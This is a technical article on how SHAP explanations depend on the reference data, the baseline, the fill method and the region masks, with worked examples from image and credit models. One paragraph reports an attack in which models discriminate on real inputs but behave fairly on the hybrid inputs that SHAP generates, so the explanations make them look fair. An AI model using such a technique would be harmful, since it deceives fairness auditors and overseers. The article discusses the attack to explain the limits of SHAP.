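# The reliability of SHAP explanations: reference data, region masks and shares of attribution

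## What does a SHAP value measure?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's savings, a number called the SHAP value, which is the part of the prediction that the method credits to that feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who produced it. SHAP values always divide up the difference between the prediction and the model's average output for some comparison group. If a hospital's model puts one patient's risk at 30% and the comparison group's average is 10%, the SHAP values of the patient's features add up to 20 percentage points. A value of 0.08 for age means that the method credits age with 8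 of those points.

Researchers often run SHAP on image classifiers. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise 82 classes of German traffic sign in computer-generated pictures, then computed SHAP values for the networks' predictions. The result for each picture is a grid of numbers over the image, positive where a patch raised the score of the class and negative where it lowered it. Because the pictures were computer-generated, the researchers also had an exact outline of every sign. In their worked example, they divide the sum of the positive values inside the outline by the sum of all positive values in the picture and get 0.8021.

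What we can conclude from that figure depends on what the numbers in the map are and how the researchers added them up. One reading is that four fifths of what drove the network's prediction lay on the sign, and one fifth on the trees, sky and houses around it. People often go further and take a high figure as evidence that a classifier is healthy, meaning that it has learned signs and not the places where signs stand. Sielemann and colleagues set out to test that assumption.

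### Dividing a payoff among players

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function $v$, which gives the payoff $v(S)$ that each possible group of players, or coalition, $S$ would earn. When player $i$ joins $S$, the payoff changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the player's marginal contribution to that coalition. This contribution usually differs between coalitions, so no single marginal contribution can serve as the player's fair credit. For example, a goalkeeper adds little to a team that already has one.

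Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, was to average them. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". One can picture the players entering a room one at a time, in an order drawn by lot, with each player receiving whatever the payoff changes by at the moment of entry. The Shapley value is the average of that receipt over all orders. For $n$ players who together form the set $N$,

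$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order of the players. Of the $n!$ orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ place the members of $S$ before $i$ and all the other players after it.

With two players only two orders exist, each with weight one half. Take an invented traffic-sign picture and let the players be the sign and its surroundings (the rest of the picture). Suppose the classifier's score for the correct class is 0.10 when both are missing, 0.70 with the sign alone, 0.20 with the surroundings alone and 0.90 for the full picture. If the sign enters first it adds 0.60, and if it enters second it adds 0.70, so

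$$\phi_{\text{sign}}=\tfrac12(0.70-0.10)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.20)=0.65.$$

The surroundings add 0.10 when they come first and 0.20 when they come second, so their SHAP value is the average, 0.15. The two values add up to 0.80, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

The average can combine positive and negative contributions. Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after the cough. Its Shapley value is therefore 1, as is the cough's. A small SHAP value may thus belong to a feature that hardly matters, or to one with substantial positive and negative effects.

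What recommends the Shapley value over other ways of splitting a payoff is a short list of properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the payoff of all players together minus the payoff of none.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal values.
- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff receives zero.
- Additivity: if one game's payoffs are the sum of two other games' payoffs, so are its values.

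*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that these four conditions uniquely determine the Shapley value even if they apply only to a given game and the games that can be built from its subgames. This suits SHAP, which explains one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula slightly differently. Their central condition is consistency, which requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

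Efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, is the most important property for SHAP users. It means that the SHAP values for one input sum to the model's prediction for that input minus a reference prediction. This is why it seems natural to speak of shares of the total.

### What stands in for a removed feature

SHAP turns a prediction into a game in which the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Running the model on the input gives the payoff of the full set of features. The payoff of a smaller coalition is harder to find because, as Lundberg and Lee put it, "most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values". A network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels cannot process a picture without its left half, and a credit model with three input fields needs all three. An older method, Shapley regression values, avoids this problem by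 training a separate model for every subset of the features, but 20 features require about a million models.

SHAP keeps the one trained model and puts something in the place of whatever it removes. The replacement is the fill. Lundberg and Lee define the payoff of a coalition as $E[f(z)\mid z_S]$, the model's average output over inputs that agree with the present one on the features in $S$. A fill of this kind is a conditional fill, because the replacement values have to be consistent with the features that remain. Real data seldom contain many records that match on a long list of features, so for practical computation they add a simplifying assumption, that the features are independent of one another. The replacement values can then come from reference data without regard to what remains (a marginal fill), and the value function becomes

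$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D}\big[f(x_S,\,Z_{N\setminus S})\big],$$

where $x_S$ holds the features that the input $x$ keeps, and $D$ is the reference distribution, the data with which SHAP compares the input.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a loan applicant who has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan request. To find the payoff of the coalition {savings, loan size}, the software keeps the applicant's values for those two features and replaces the payment history with a reference applicant's. It does this for each reference applicant, runs the model on each resulting hybrid, and averages the outputs. The change in the result when the applicant's own payment history is restored is one marginal contribution of payment history.

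When a coalition is empty, every feature comes from the reference data, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average output on $D$, which is the reference prediction in the efficiency property. The dependence on $D$ is clearest for a linear model with independent features, where Lundberg and Lee's formula gives feature $i$ the value $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, its weight times its difference from the reference average. Even a feature with a large weight gets a SHAP value of zero if its value in the input equals that average. Different reference data can therefore produce different SHAP values for the same model and input.

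None of this breaks the Shapley properties, but they only determine how to divide $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$ once somebody has chosen the players and fixed the payoff of every coalition. They don't determine those choices. Suppose the four scores for the invented picture came from filling removed parts with flat grey. Switching to a blur, which leaves a trace of the sign's red rim, raises the score for the surroundings alone from 0.20 to 0.40. If the other three scores stay the same, for simplicity, the sign's value drops from 0.65 to 0.55 and that of the surroundings rises from 0.15 to 0.25. Both divisions add up to 0.80 and satisfy every condition on the list, so game theory gives no reason to prefer either. The wording of Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem includes this restriction, since the theorem holds for a given mapping from "present or absent" to actual model inputs.

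### How software estimates the values

An exact calculation needs the payoff of every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. Sielemann and colleagues cut each picture into a 7-by-7 grid, which makes 49 players and roughly 563 trillion coalitions. Their software evaluated a sample of 1,000. All practical SHAP methods for large models take a similar shortcut, and three of these methods matter for images.

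Kernel SHAP, the method in the traffic-sign study, works with any model. It picks a sample of coalitions, fills in the features missing from each, and records the model's outputs. It then fits a weighted linear regression to those outputs, with each feature coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Lundberg and Lee derived weights, largest for very small and very large coalitions, that make the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values when every coalition is included. Because Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of coalitions, its coefficients are estimates of those values.

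Deep SHAP computes values for small components of a neural network, where the calculation is easy, and passes them backwards layer by layer to the input. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) showed how to handle a whole reference distribution by explaining the input against one reference point (a baseline) at a time and averaging the results. The backward pass treats nonlinear parts of the network as if they were linear between baseline and input, so individual values are approximate, although their sum is still correct.

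The partition method saves computation by grouping pixels. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) describe in *ShapBPT* how it starts with the whole image and repeatedly cuts the rectangle with the largest value in half along its longer side, until it reaches its limit on model evaluations. It then divides the value of each remaining rectangle evenly among its pixels. Because the pixels are in nested groups, the result is an Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to such groups. According to the SHAP software documentation, the two values are equal for linear models. For other models, the result depends on the grouping. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that common segmentations, including plain rectangles, violate consistency properties that a hierarchy of image regions should have.

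### From a map to a region share

A map of SHAP values is hard to compare across thousands of pictures, so researchers boil it down. They draw an outline around a region, add up the values inside it, and divide by the total for the whole input. The quotient is the region share. In its simplest form, for a region $R$,

$$\text{share}(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i}{\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i}.$$

By the efficiency property, the denominator equals the prediction minus the reference prediction, so the share is the fraction of that difference that SHAP attributes to the region. For the same classifier, the sign's share in the invented picture is 0.65/0.80 (about 81%) with the grey fill and 0.55/0.80 (about 69%) with the blur.

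"Background" and "mask" each have two meanings in this literature. In the SHAP software, "background" means the reference data, and the documentation of SHAP's kernel method describes a "background dataset" for features that it sets to "missing". In computer vision, and in the title of the traffic-sign study, the background is everything in the picture outside the object. Calling the first the "reference distribution" and the second the "surroundings" avoids confusion. A masker in the SHAP software hides features during the computation. According to SHAP's documentation, the masker for images replaces hidden regions with a given value, a blur, or inpainting (a reconstruction from neighbouring pixels). A region mask is the outline that a researcher lays over the finished map. Changing the region mask changes only which SHAP values are summed, whereas changing the masker can change the values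 themselves.

Four choices, then, lie behind any region share, and the traffic-sign figure of 0.8021 rests on one particular setting of each.

| Choice | What it decides | Setting in Sielemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | What SHAP compares the input with | A single baseline of zeros |
| Fill | What replaces a removed feature | The baseline's zeros |
| Players | Which units receive a value | 49 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels |
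| Summary | Which values to add, and how | The renderer's outline of the sign; positive values only |

The reference distribution and the fill are the same here because a constant baseline leaves only one possible replacement value. They differ when the reference is a collection of real images, because one can draw replacement patches from it with or without regard to the rest of the image being explained. A blur needs no collection because it is computed from that image itself. Practice varies widely. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses mid-grey in its main experiments, with further runs on blur, random noise, white, black and each image's mean colour.

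SHAP values depend on the choice of players, which is easy to overlook because the finished map looks like a picture whatever its units were. If Sielemann and colleagues had treated the sign as one player and everything else as another, the game would have been different, and the sign's value need not have equalled the sum of the values of the blocks that cover it. They also calculate shares of attribution in two ways. Their general definition divides by the sum of the absolute values of all attributions in the picture, while their worked example divides by the sum of the positive ones alone. The two denominators are equal only when no block has a negative value.

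## How does the reference data change a SHAP value?

SHAP values divide up the difference between a prediction and the reference prediction, so one can read each value as part of an answer to the question "why this output rather than that of the reference?" Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 28%. The SHAP values have a larger difference to explain if she is compared only with the applicants whom the bank accepted than if she is compared with all applicants. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* tells users of Amazon's machine-learning service to expect different explanations of the same prediction when they change the baseline.

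### A linear model, step by step

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear model, $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, where $b$ is a constant. Let $\mu_j$ be the average of feature $j$ in the reference data. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so under marginal fill the payoff of a coalition $S$ is

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\mu_j.$$

When feature $i$ joins $S$, the term $w_i\mu_i$ gives way to $w_ix_i$ and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ whatever else $S$ contains, and the Shapley average of identical numbers is that number:

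$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

Lundberg and Lee give this formula for independent features, but it also holds for dependent features under marginal fill, which ignores any dependence between them. Their paper gives the reference output as $b$, but for the values to add up to the prediction, it must be $b+\sum_j w_j\mu_j$, the model's average output on the reference data.

Take $f(x)=x_1+2x_2$ and the input $(4,3)$, for which the output is 10.

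| Reference | Output at the reference | Value of $x_1$ | Value of $x_2$ | Share of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| (2, 3) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Both, equally weighted | 4 (average) | 3 | 3 | 50% |

The model and the input are the same in every row. Although $x_2$ has twice the weight of $x_1$, it gets no credit against $(2,3)$ because the input and that reference have the same value of $x_2$, so $x_2$ cannot explain any of the difference between 8 and 10. The 100% share for $x_1$ therefore does not mean that the model relies only on $x_1$.

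Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) showed the same thing with working software in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*. Their model adds four inputs, and they explained its output for $(1,2,3,4)$. With a baseline of zeros, the SHAP values were 1, 2, 3 and 4. When they replaced the zeros with 100 reference points drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, the reference output rose to 20.36 and the SHAP values became −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The linear formula predicts about −4, −3, −2 and −1 because each feature's reference average is close to 5. The small deviations come from the random draw.

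Both sets of values correctly account for an output of 10, but the ranking of the inputs is reversed. The fourth input's share of the total falls from 40% under the zero baseline to 9% under the uniform draws, while the first input's share rises from 10% to 37%. Geada and colleagues consider the second set less intuitive and a poor picture of how the model works. That seems right for a sum, where setting a term to zero is the same as leaving it out. But they concede that choosing zeros required intimate knowledge of the model, which nobody has for the kind of model that needs SHAP.

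### Why values average over references and shares do not

In the table's last row, the values 3 and 3 are the averages of the values in the two rows above. This is true of any model, linear or not. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that the SHAP values for a reference distribution $D$ are the average of the SHAP values for single references drawn from it:

$$\phi_i(v_D)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\big[\phi_i(v_r)\big],$$

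where $v_r$ is the game in which every removed feature takes its value from the one reference point $r$. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses the names Baseline Shapley for the single-reference version and Random Baseline Shapley for the average.

The proof uses the fact that, for every coalition $S$, the payoff under $D$ is by definition the average of the payoffs under the single references, $v_D(S)=\mathbb{E}[v_r(S)]$. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of payoffs whose weights depend only on the sizes of the coalitions, so averaging the payoffs first gives the same result as averaging the Shapley values afterwards. The theorem doesn't extend to conditional fill, because the reference records that matter then change with the features that remain, and there is no fixed set of single-reference games to average over.

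Replacing a large reference collection with its average input doesn't affect the SHAP values of a linear model, but for other models it can change even their total. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) point this out in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, where they criticise the original form of Deep SHAP for making this replacement. Hentschel (2026) gives a small example in a self-published paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*. Let $f(x)=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, where the two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The output at the average input is 1, but the average output is 2. SHAP values computed against the average input therefore add up to 1 more than those computed against the population.

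Shares behave differently because the reference changes their denominator too. Write $\Delta(r)=f(x)-f(r)$ for the gap between the input's output and that of reference $r$, and $s(r)$ for a region's share of that gap. If one averages the SHAP values first and then divides, the share is

$$\text{share}(D)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta(r)\,s(r)]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta(r)]}.$$

The share computed from the averaged maps is a mean of the single-reference shares, weighted by their gaps. In the example the gaps are 10 and 2, which gives $(10\times40\%+2\times100\%)/12=50\%$. Averaging the two shares directly gives 70%, so two researchers with the same picture, classifier and references could report different numbers.

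The problem gets worse when some references have a higher output than the input. If we replace $(2,3)$ with $(4,8)$, where the output is 20, the values for our input relative to that reference are 0 and −10. Averaging these with the values for $(0,0)$ gives 2 and −2, which add up to zero, so the shares are undefined. Used alone, $(4,8)$ gives $x_1$ a share of 0%, and $(0,0)$ gives it 40%.

Positive and negative values can also cancel when they are averaged over the reference data, which hides a feature before anyone computes a share. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals for 9 p.m. Averaged over the reference data, the hour of the day had a SHAP value of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute value of any feature in more than 60% of the single-reference comparisons. When they grouped references that led to similar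 values, the hour's value was +140 in a group with an average forecast of 28 rentals and −247 in a group with an average of 375. The hour matters a great deal to this model, but its average value is small because 9 p.m. is neither a busy nor a quiet time. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the single-reference values before relying on their mean.

### The blind spot of a constant baseline

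If a pixel already has the baseline colour, which SHAP uses to replace removed pixels, removing it changes nothing. The pixel is therefore a null player, and its SHAP value is exactly zero for any model and any exact method of calculation. If all the pixels in a region have the baseline colour, the region's share is zero even if the model cannot classify the picture without it.

A credit model may lower its estimate of risk because an applicant has no earlier default. If the feature is coded 1 for a default and 0 for none, SHAP with a baseline of zeros always attributes none of that reduction to the missing default. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) describe this problem for yes-or-no features in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* and call it "zero-baseline insensitivity".

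In images, the problem also affects pixels that are close to the baseline colour but don't match it exactly. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) argues that such pixels tend to receive too little credit and pixels far from the baseline colour too much, so a black baseline favours white pixels even where the object is black. Chen and colleagues looked for this bias in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They explained the same images once against an all-black image and once against 1,000 random training images. The explained images contained many dark pixels, which received little of the attribution against the black image but a large amount against the training images. The researchers found the same bias with two other attribution methods that use baselines.

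Changing the reference data can move credit between an object and its surroundings. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) divides images into an 8-by-8 grid and compares a baseline of zeros with colours optimised separately for each cell. The Shapley values fell mainly on the surroundings with zeros and mainly on the objects with the learned colours. I would not take this as proof that the learned colours are better, because the comparison rests on example maps. A map concentrated on the object is more accurate only if the network relied on the object, which is usually what one is trying to find out.

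The colour that "zero" represents also depends on how the researchers prepared the pixels. If they scaled brightness to run from 0 to 1, zero is black. Many image pipelines then subtract the average of each colour channel, which makes zero the average colour of the training data, often a dull grey. Izzo and colleagues make the same point about standardised features in general, for which the vector of zeros is the average input. Pixels that match the baseline get no credit, so a black baseline hides any contribution from the black numerals on a speed-limit sign, and a grey one may hide almost all of the road's. Using large blocks of pixels as players reduces the effect, since a block of 32 by 32 pixels seldom has a single colour, but the pixels that match the baseline still add nothing when SHAP restores the block. If a methods section mentions only a "zero baseline", readers can't tell which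 colour got no credit.

### Which reference is right?

Nobody has found a reference that suits every task. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons, including one in which zeros, two kinds of noise, blurred images and the most distant possible image were tested and none was clearly best. For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a neutral reference point rarely exists. Most serious proposals instead choose the reference to fit the question that the explanation has to answer.

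**The training population.** Analysts usually use the training data, or a random sample of it, as the reference. They don't have to choose a special group, and the SHAP values then explain how a prediction differs from the model's typical output. Using varied images also greatly reduces the blind spot for pixels that match the reference, because a pixel that matches one image will differ from others.

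The drawback is that a feature's credit now depends on how common its value is. Merrick and Taly show this with an invented model that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and good at lifting. The model treats the two conditions symmetrically, but in the reference data 90% of applicants are male and only half are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, being male gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45, because being male hardly distinguishes him from the other applicants. Similarly, a stretch of sky may receive little credit even though a classifier depends on it, because most of the reference photographs have sky in the same place.

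Choosing reference values without regard to how common they are can also distort SHAP values. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Merrick and Taly drew reference values uniformly from the whole range of each feature. For one person with no capital gains, that feature received −0.79, nearly all the negative attribution. More than 90% of the people in the data have no capital gains either, but uniform draws almost never produce an exact zero, so the person was compared almost entirely with people who had some. When the reference values came from the real data, the feature received only −0.03.

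Even a random reference sample needs to be described carefully, because it may contain few rare events. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, the reference for a hospital warning system is 100 randomly chosen stretches of patient data. Only 4.4% of stretches contain a medical event, so about four or five of the 100 do. The researchers no longer call the sample "representative" and now say that the SHAP values compare a patient with typical, mostly uneventful physiology.

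For reference data from a single population, *RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full data set makes a negligible difference, provided that the two have similar distributions. It also cites earlier work in which manipulated or heavily skewed reference data distorted the results. In a test on California house prices, Geada and colleagues likewise got very similar SHAP values from a random sample, 100 cluster centres and all 16,512 training records. Strictly speaking, however, cluster centres define a different reference distribution, so Hwang and colleagues treat them as leading to a different target rather than an approximation of the same one.

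Merrick and Taly want the user to choose reference data that suits the question. Psychologists have found that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and what counts as normal depends on who is asking. A student who wants to know why an essay got a B+ should compare it with essays that got an A−, rather than with all the essays.

Their main example uses data from Lending Club, an American loan company. The model gave a high-income borrower a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When the reference data was all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts received a SHAP value of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each rounded to 0.00. When it was only accepted applicants, whose average score was 0.05, the number of recently opened accounts received 0.11 and the other three features received between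 0.02 and 0.03 each. By these rounded figures, the share of the total attributed to recent accounts fell from about three quarters to about half, even though their SHAP value rose.

Chen and colleagues also varied the reference data, using a model of 15-year mortality. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, age and gender contributed most to the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, gender no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more. They argue that an epidemiologist would make the second comparison anyway, and suggest forming reference groups by clustering patients on traits they cannot change, such as age and gender.

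By choosing the references, the analyst can decide part of the answer in advance. A feature gets a SHAP value of zero if all the references match the input on it, as $x_2$ did against $(2,3)$. Amazon's guidance recommends setting demographic attributes in the references to the applicant's own values to isolate the other features. This is sensible for finding out what an applicant could do differently. It would be badly wrong for an audit of discrimination, because gender would get zero even in a model that used nothing but gender to separate applicants. Similarly, if the references for an image show the same street with a different sign, the unchanged surroundings get zero and the sign's share is 100% by construction.

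A counterfactual is an input close to the one being explained for which the model makes a different decision. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) use a set of counterfactuals as the reference data, which compares a rejected applicant with similar people whom the model would accept. They do this because accepted applicants in general may have paid off a mortgage decades ago, and knowing that is little help to somebody with a new account and no house. In their two-feature illustration, one feature counts in the applicant's favour when the reference data is the training set and against her when it is a set of counterfactuals.

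They tested the method on tree-based models and three public data sets, using the 100 nearest suitable neighbours as counterfactuals. It did best on a score they had designed themselves to measure how well an explanation guides a user towards a different decision. Since the method was built for that same purpose, the result supports using counterfactual references to give advice but provides little evidence about other uses. They also had to add arrows to the SHAP values to show the direction of change, because a large value for income doesn't show whether income should go up or down.

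Using counterfactuals as references has a serious drawback for region shares. Each input has its own references, so the shares for two pictures are measured against different things. The shares also depend on the procedure that finds the counterfactuals, and Hentschel notes that realistic ones are hard to generate when the inputs have many dimensions. If the references lie close to the decision boundary, an input just on the wrong side of it has a total attribution near zero. Because this total is the denominator, the input's shares can take almost any size.

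Izzo and colleagues looked for a prediction-neutral reference, a single baseline at which the model is undecided, such as one with a predicted probability of 0.5, so that SHAP values explain the distance from the decision threshold. The computation their search requires grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers in the network, and Hentschel objects that the resulting point can lie far from any real data. He proposes using real records whose predictions are close to the model's average output, so that each reference is realistic and close to the output level the user wants to compare against.

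Two reference datasets with the same average output can produce different SHAP values. For Hentschel's equation $f(x)=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, the full population has the same average output as the neutral records, which are those with an output near 2. Against the full population, each feature's SHAP value averages zero over many inputs. Against the neutral records, the averages were 0.62 for $x_1$ and −0.56 for $x_2$. The average for $x_2$ is negative because the neutral records tend to have an above-average $x_2$, so a typical input has a lower $x_2$ than they do.

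Neutral references have an advantage for region shares, which follows from the weighted-mean formula above. When all references have nearly the same output, their gaps are nearly equal, so the mean of the shares is close to the share of the mean values. But there may be few records near the neutral level, and the analyst then has to accept some that are further away. In Hentschel's test on handwritten digits, the neutral references had a distance of 0.16 from the neutral output, compared with 0.27 for a random sample and 2.13 for a black image. An accurate digit classifier seldom gives a neutral output, so I suspect that its neutral images are rather odd. The reference set also depends on the fitted model. Two classifiers will usually have different neutral records, so a difference between their region shares may come from the records. Pasting parts of real references into a picture can still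 produce unrealistic hybrids, and Hentschel leaves this problem with the fill open.

Experiments have not settled which of these references is best. Izzo and colleagues replaced the features that each baseline had ranked highest and retrained their models, reasoning that losing important features should hurt performance most. Random draws from the data did best on synthetic data, and the neutral baseline did best on credit-card data. They judged the two about equally good at ranking features. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies SHAP to networks that simulate physical processes, compared a baseline of zeros with each sample's own mean and found no meaningful difference in how faithful the explanations were when each baseline was judged by its own standard. It also warns that maps from different baselines need not be correlated. Two maps can therefore disagree even when each is accurate for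 its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, ask researchers to publish the assumptions behind an attribution, including its reference, along with the heatmap.

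## How should a removed feature be filled in?

After choosing the reference data, an analyst still has to choose how to draw replacement values from it. Marginal fill draws them without regard to the features that are kept, while conditional fill draws values consistent with those features. The two rules give the same SHAP values if the features are independent. If the features are related, as the parts of a photograph nearly always are, one rule can give a nonzero SHAP value to a feature that gets zero under the other.

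### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the disagreement with a small example. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 0 in half the records and both 1 in the other half. The model returns $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two features is 1/2.

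| | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff with neither feature kept | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Payoff with only $x_1$ kept | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff with only $x_2$ kept | 1/2 | 1 |
| Payoff with both kept | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of $x_1$** | **1/2** | **1/4** |
| **SHAP value of $x_2$** | **0** | **1/4** |

The payoffs differ only when SHAP keeps $x_2$ and removes $x_1$. A marginal fill then draws $x_1$ from all the records and gets 0 and 1 equally often. A conditional fill draws it only from records in which $x_2$ is 1, where $x_1$ is also always 1. Knowing $x_2$ therefore raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, even though the model doesn't use it. Under conditional fill, $x_2$ adds 1/2 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1/4.

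Janzing and colleagues point out that the null-player property applies to the game, not the model, so giving credit to a feature that the model ignores need not violate it. In the game that conditional fill creates, $x_2$ changes a payoff, and the Shapley formula treats a change caused by the fill the same as one caused by the model.

The same thing can happen in a photograph. Suppose a classifier distinguishes two equally common kinds of traffic sign using only the sign itself, but one kind always stands beside a motorway and the other always stands in a town. A perfect conditional fill gives the scenery half the credit, so the sign's region share is 50% even though the classifier doesn't use the scenery.

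Scenery can get credit even if it doesn't predict the sign perfectly. If it predicts the right sign with probability $q$, the payoff for the scenery alone is $q$ and its share of the credit is $q-\tfrac12$. Scenery that is right 90% of the time gets 40% of the credit, and scenery that is right half the time gets none.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal fill is correct. Their argument is about causes. A person's actual age is one thing and the number in a model's age field is another. In the world, age may be related to income, but a user can type any number into any field, and the output depends only on what the fields contain. To measure what one field does, we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for interventions,

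$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\big],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the payoff under marginal fill. To use it, an analyst only has to know that the inputs cause the output, and can stay agnostic about what causes what in the world.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal fill, which Lundberg and Lee offered as an approximation, is the right quantity, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more closely make it worse. Their version of marginal fill takes all the removed features from the same reference record, so the filled-in values are consistent with one another but may not match the features SHAP keeps. In an image, every replacement patch would come from one reference photograph.

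Filling in a removed feature without regard to the features that were kept can produce records that cannot exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. Suppose the first two are 2 and 3, so the third is 6. If SHAP keeps the first two and takes the third from another record, it may run the model on (2, 3, −0.5). The training data contained no records like this, so the model's output for it is unreliable, but that output still enters the SHAP values.

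The two-feature example has the same problem. To find the payoff of $x_2$ alone, marginal fill runs the model on (0, 1), which never occurs. Two other models, one returning $x_1x_2$ and the other $x_2$, agree with the original on every real record. At (1, 1), marginal fill gives the two features 1/2 and 0 for the original model, 1/4 and 1/4 for $x_1x_2$, and 0 and 1/2 for $x_2$. Conditional fill gives 1/4 and 1/4 for all three models.

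Much of the dispute is about whether those three models are different. They are different functions, and someone who plans to use the model in new conditions, where the two features may no longer vary together, needs to know which one they have. Anyone who cares only about inputs like those in the data can treat them as the same model and the differences between their marginal values as noise.

Model builders can also exploit these differences. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature when given real records but behave differently on the unrealistic hybrids that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair. The attack works because, under marginal fill, SHAP bases much of its explanation on inputs for which nobody checks the model's behaviour.

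Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, favor conditional fill. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and they extend Kernel SHAP to dependent features. In their tests, the extended method came closer than the original to what they call the true Shapley values, which they define using conditional fill. Janzing and colleagues reject that definition, so these results can't settle the disagreement.

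Giving credit to a feature that the model doesn't read can also be useful. A lender's model may leave out race but use postcodes that stand in for it, a practice known as redlining. If an auditor includes race among the players, conditional fill can give it credit because it helps to predict the postcode, while marginal fill always gives it zero. Kumar and colleagues present this as an advantage of conditional fill for finding proxies.

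They also list its drawbacks. An exact calculation with $d$ features requires $2^d$ different distributions, one for each set of features that SHAP might keep. In practice the analyst has to build a second model, of the data, and its errors affect the SHAP values computed for the first model.

The values also depend on which redundant features the analyst includes. If we add a third feature that always equals the other two, conditional fill gives each of the three 1/6. The value for the feature that the model reads therefore drops from 1/4, although the model hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues observe that two fairness audits of effectively the same function could report different figures for a sensitive feature, depending on whether a perfectly correlated feature is also included.

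Frye and colleagues propose a remedy that uses causal knowledge to limit the orders in which features enter, so that known causes always come before their effects. In our example, whichever feature is the cause enters first and receives the whole 1/2, even if it is $x_2$, which the model doesn't read. The method gives up the symmetry condition. Kumar and colleagues also consider its sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

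*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes the fill rather than the order, so that setting a feature alters its real-world effects but not its causes. In our example, $x_2$ would then get credit only if it caused $x_1$. The paper reserves "causal" for these values because "interventional" already refers to marginal fill, which treats the model's inputs as causes of its output and ignores causal links among the features. "Interventional SHAP" in a methods section can therefore be read as marginal fill.

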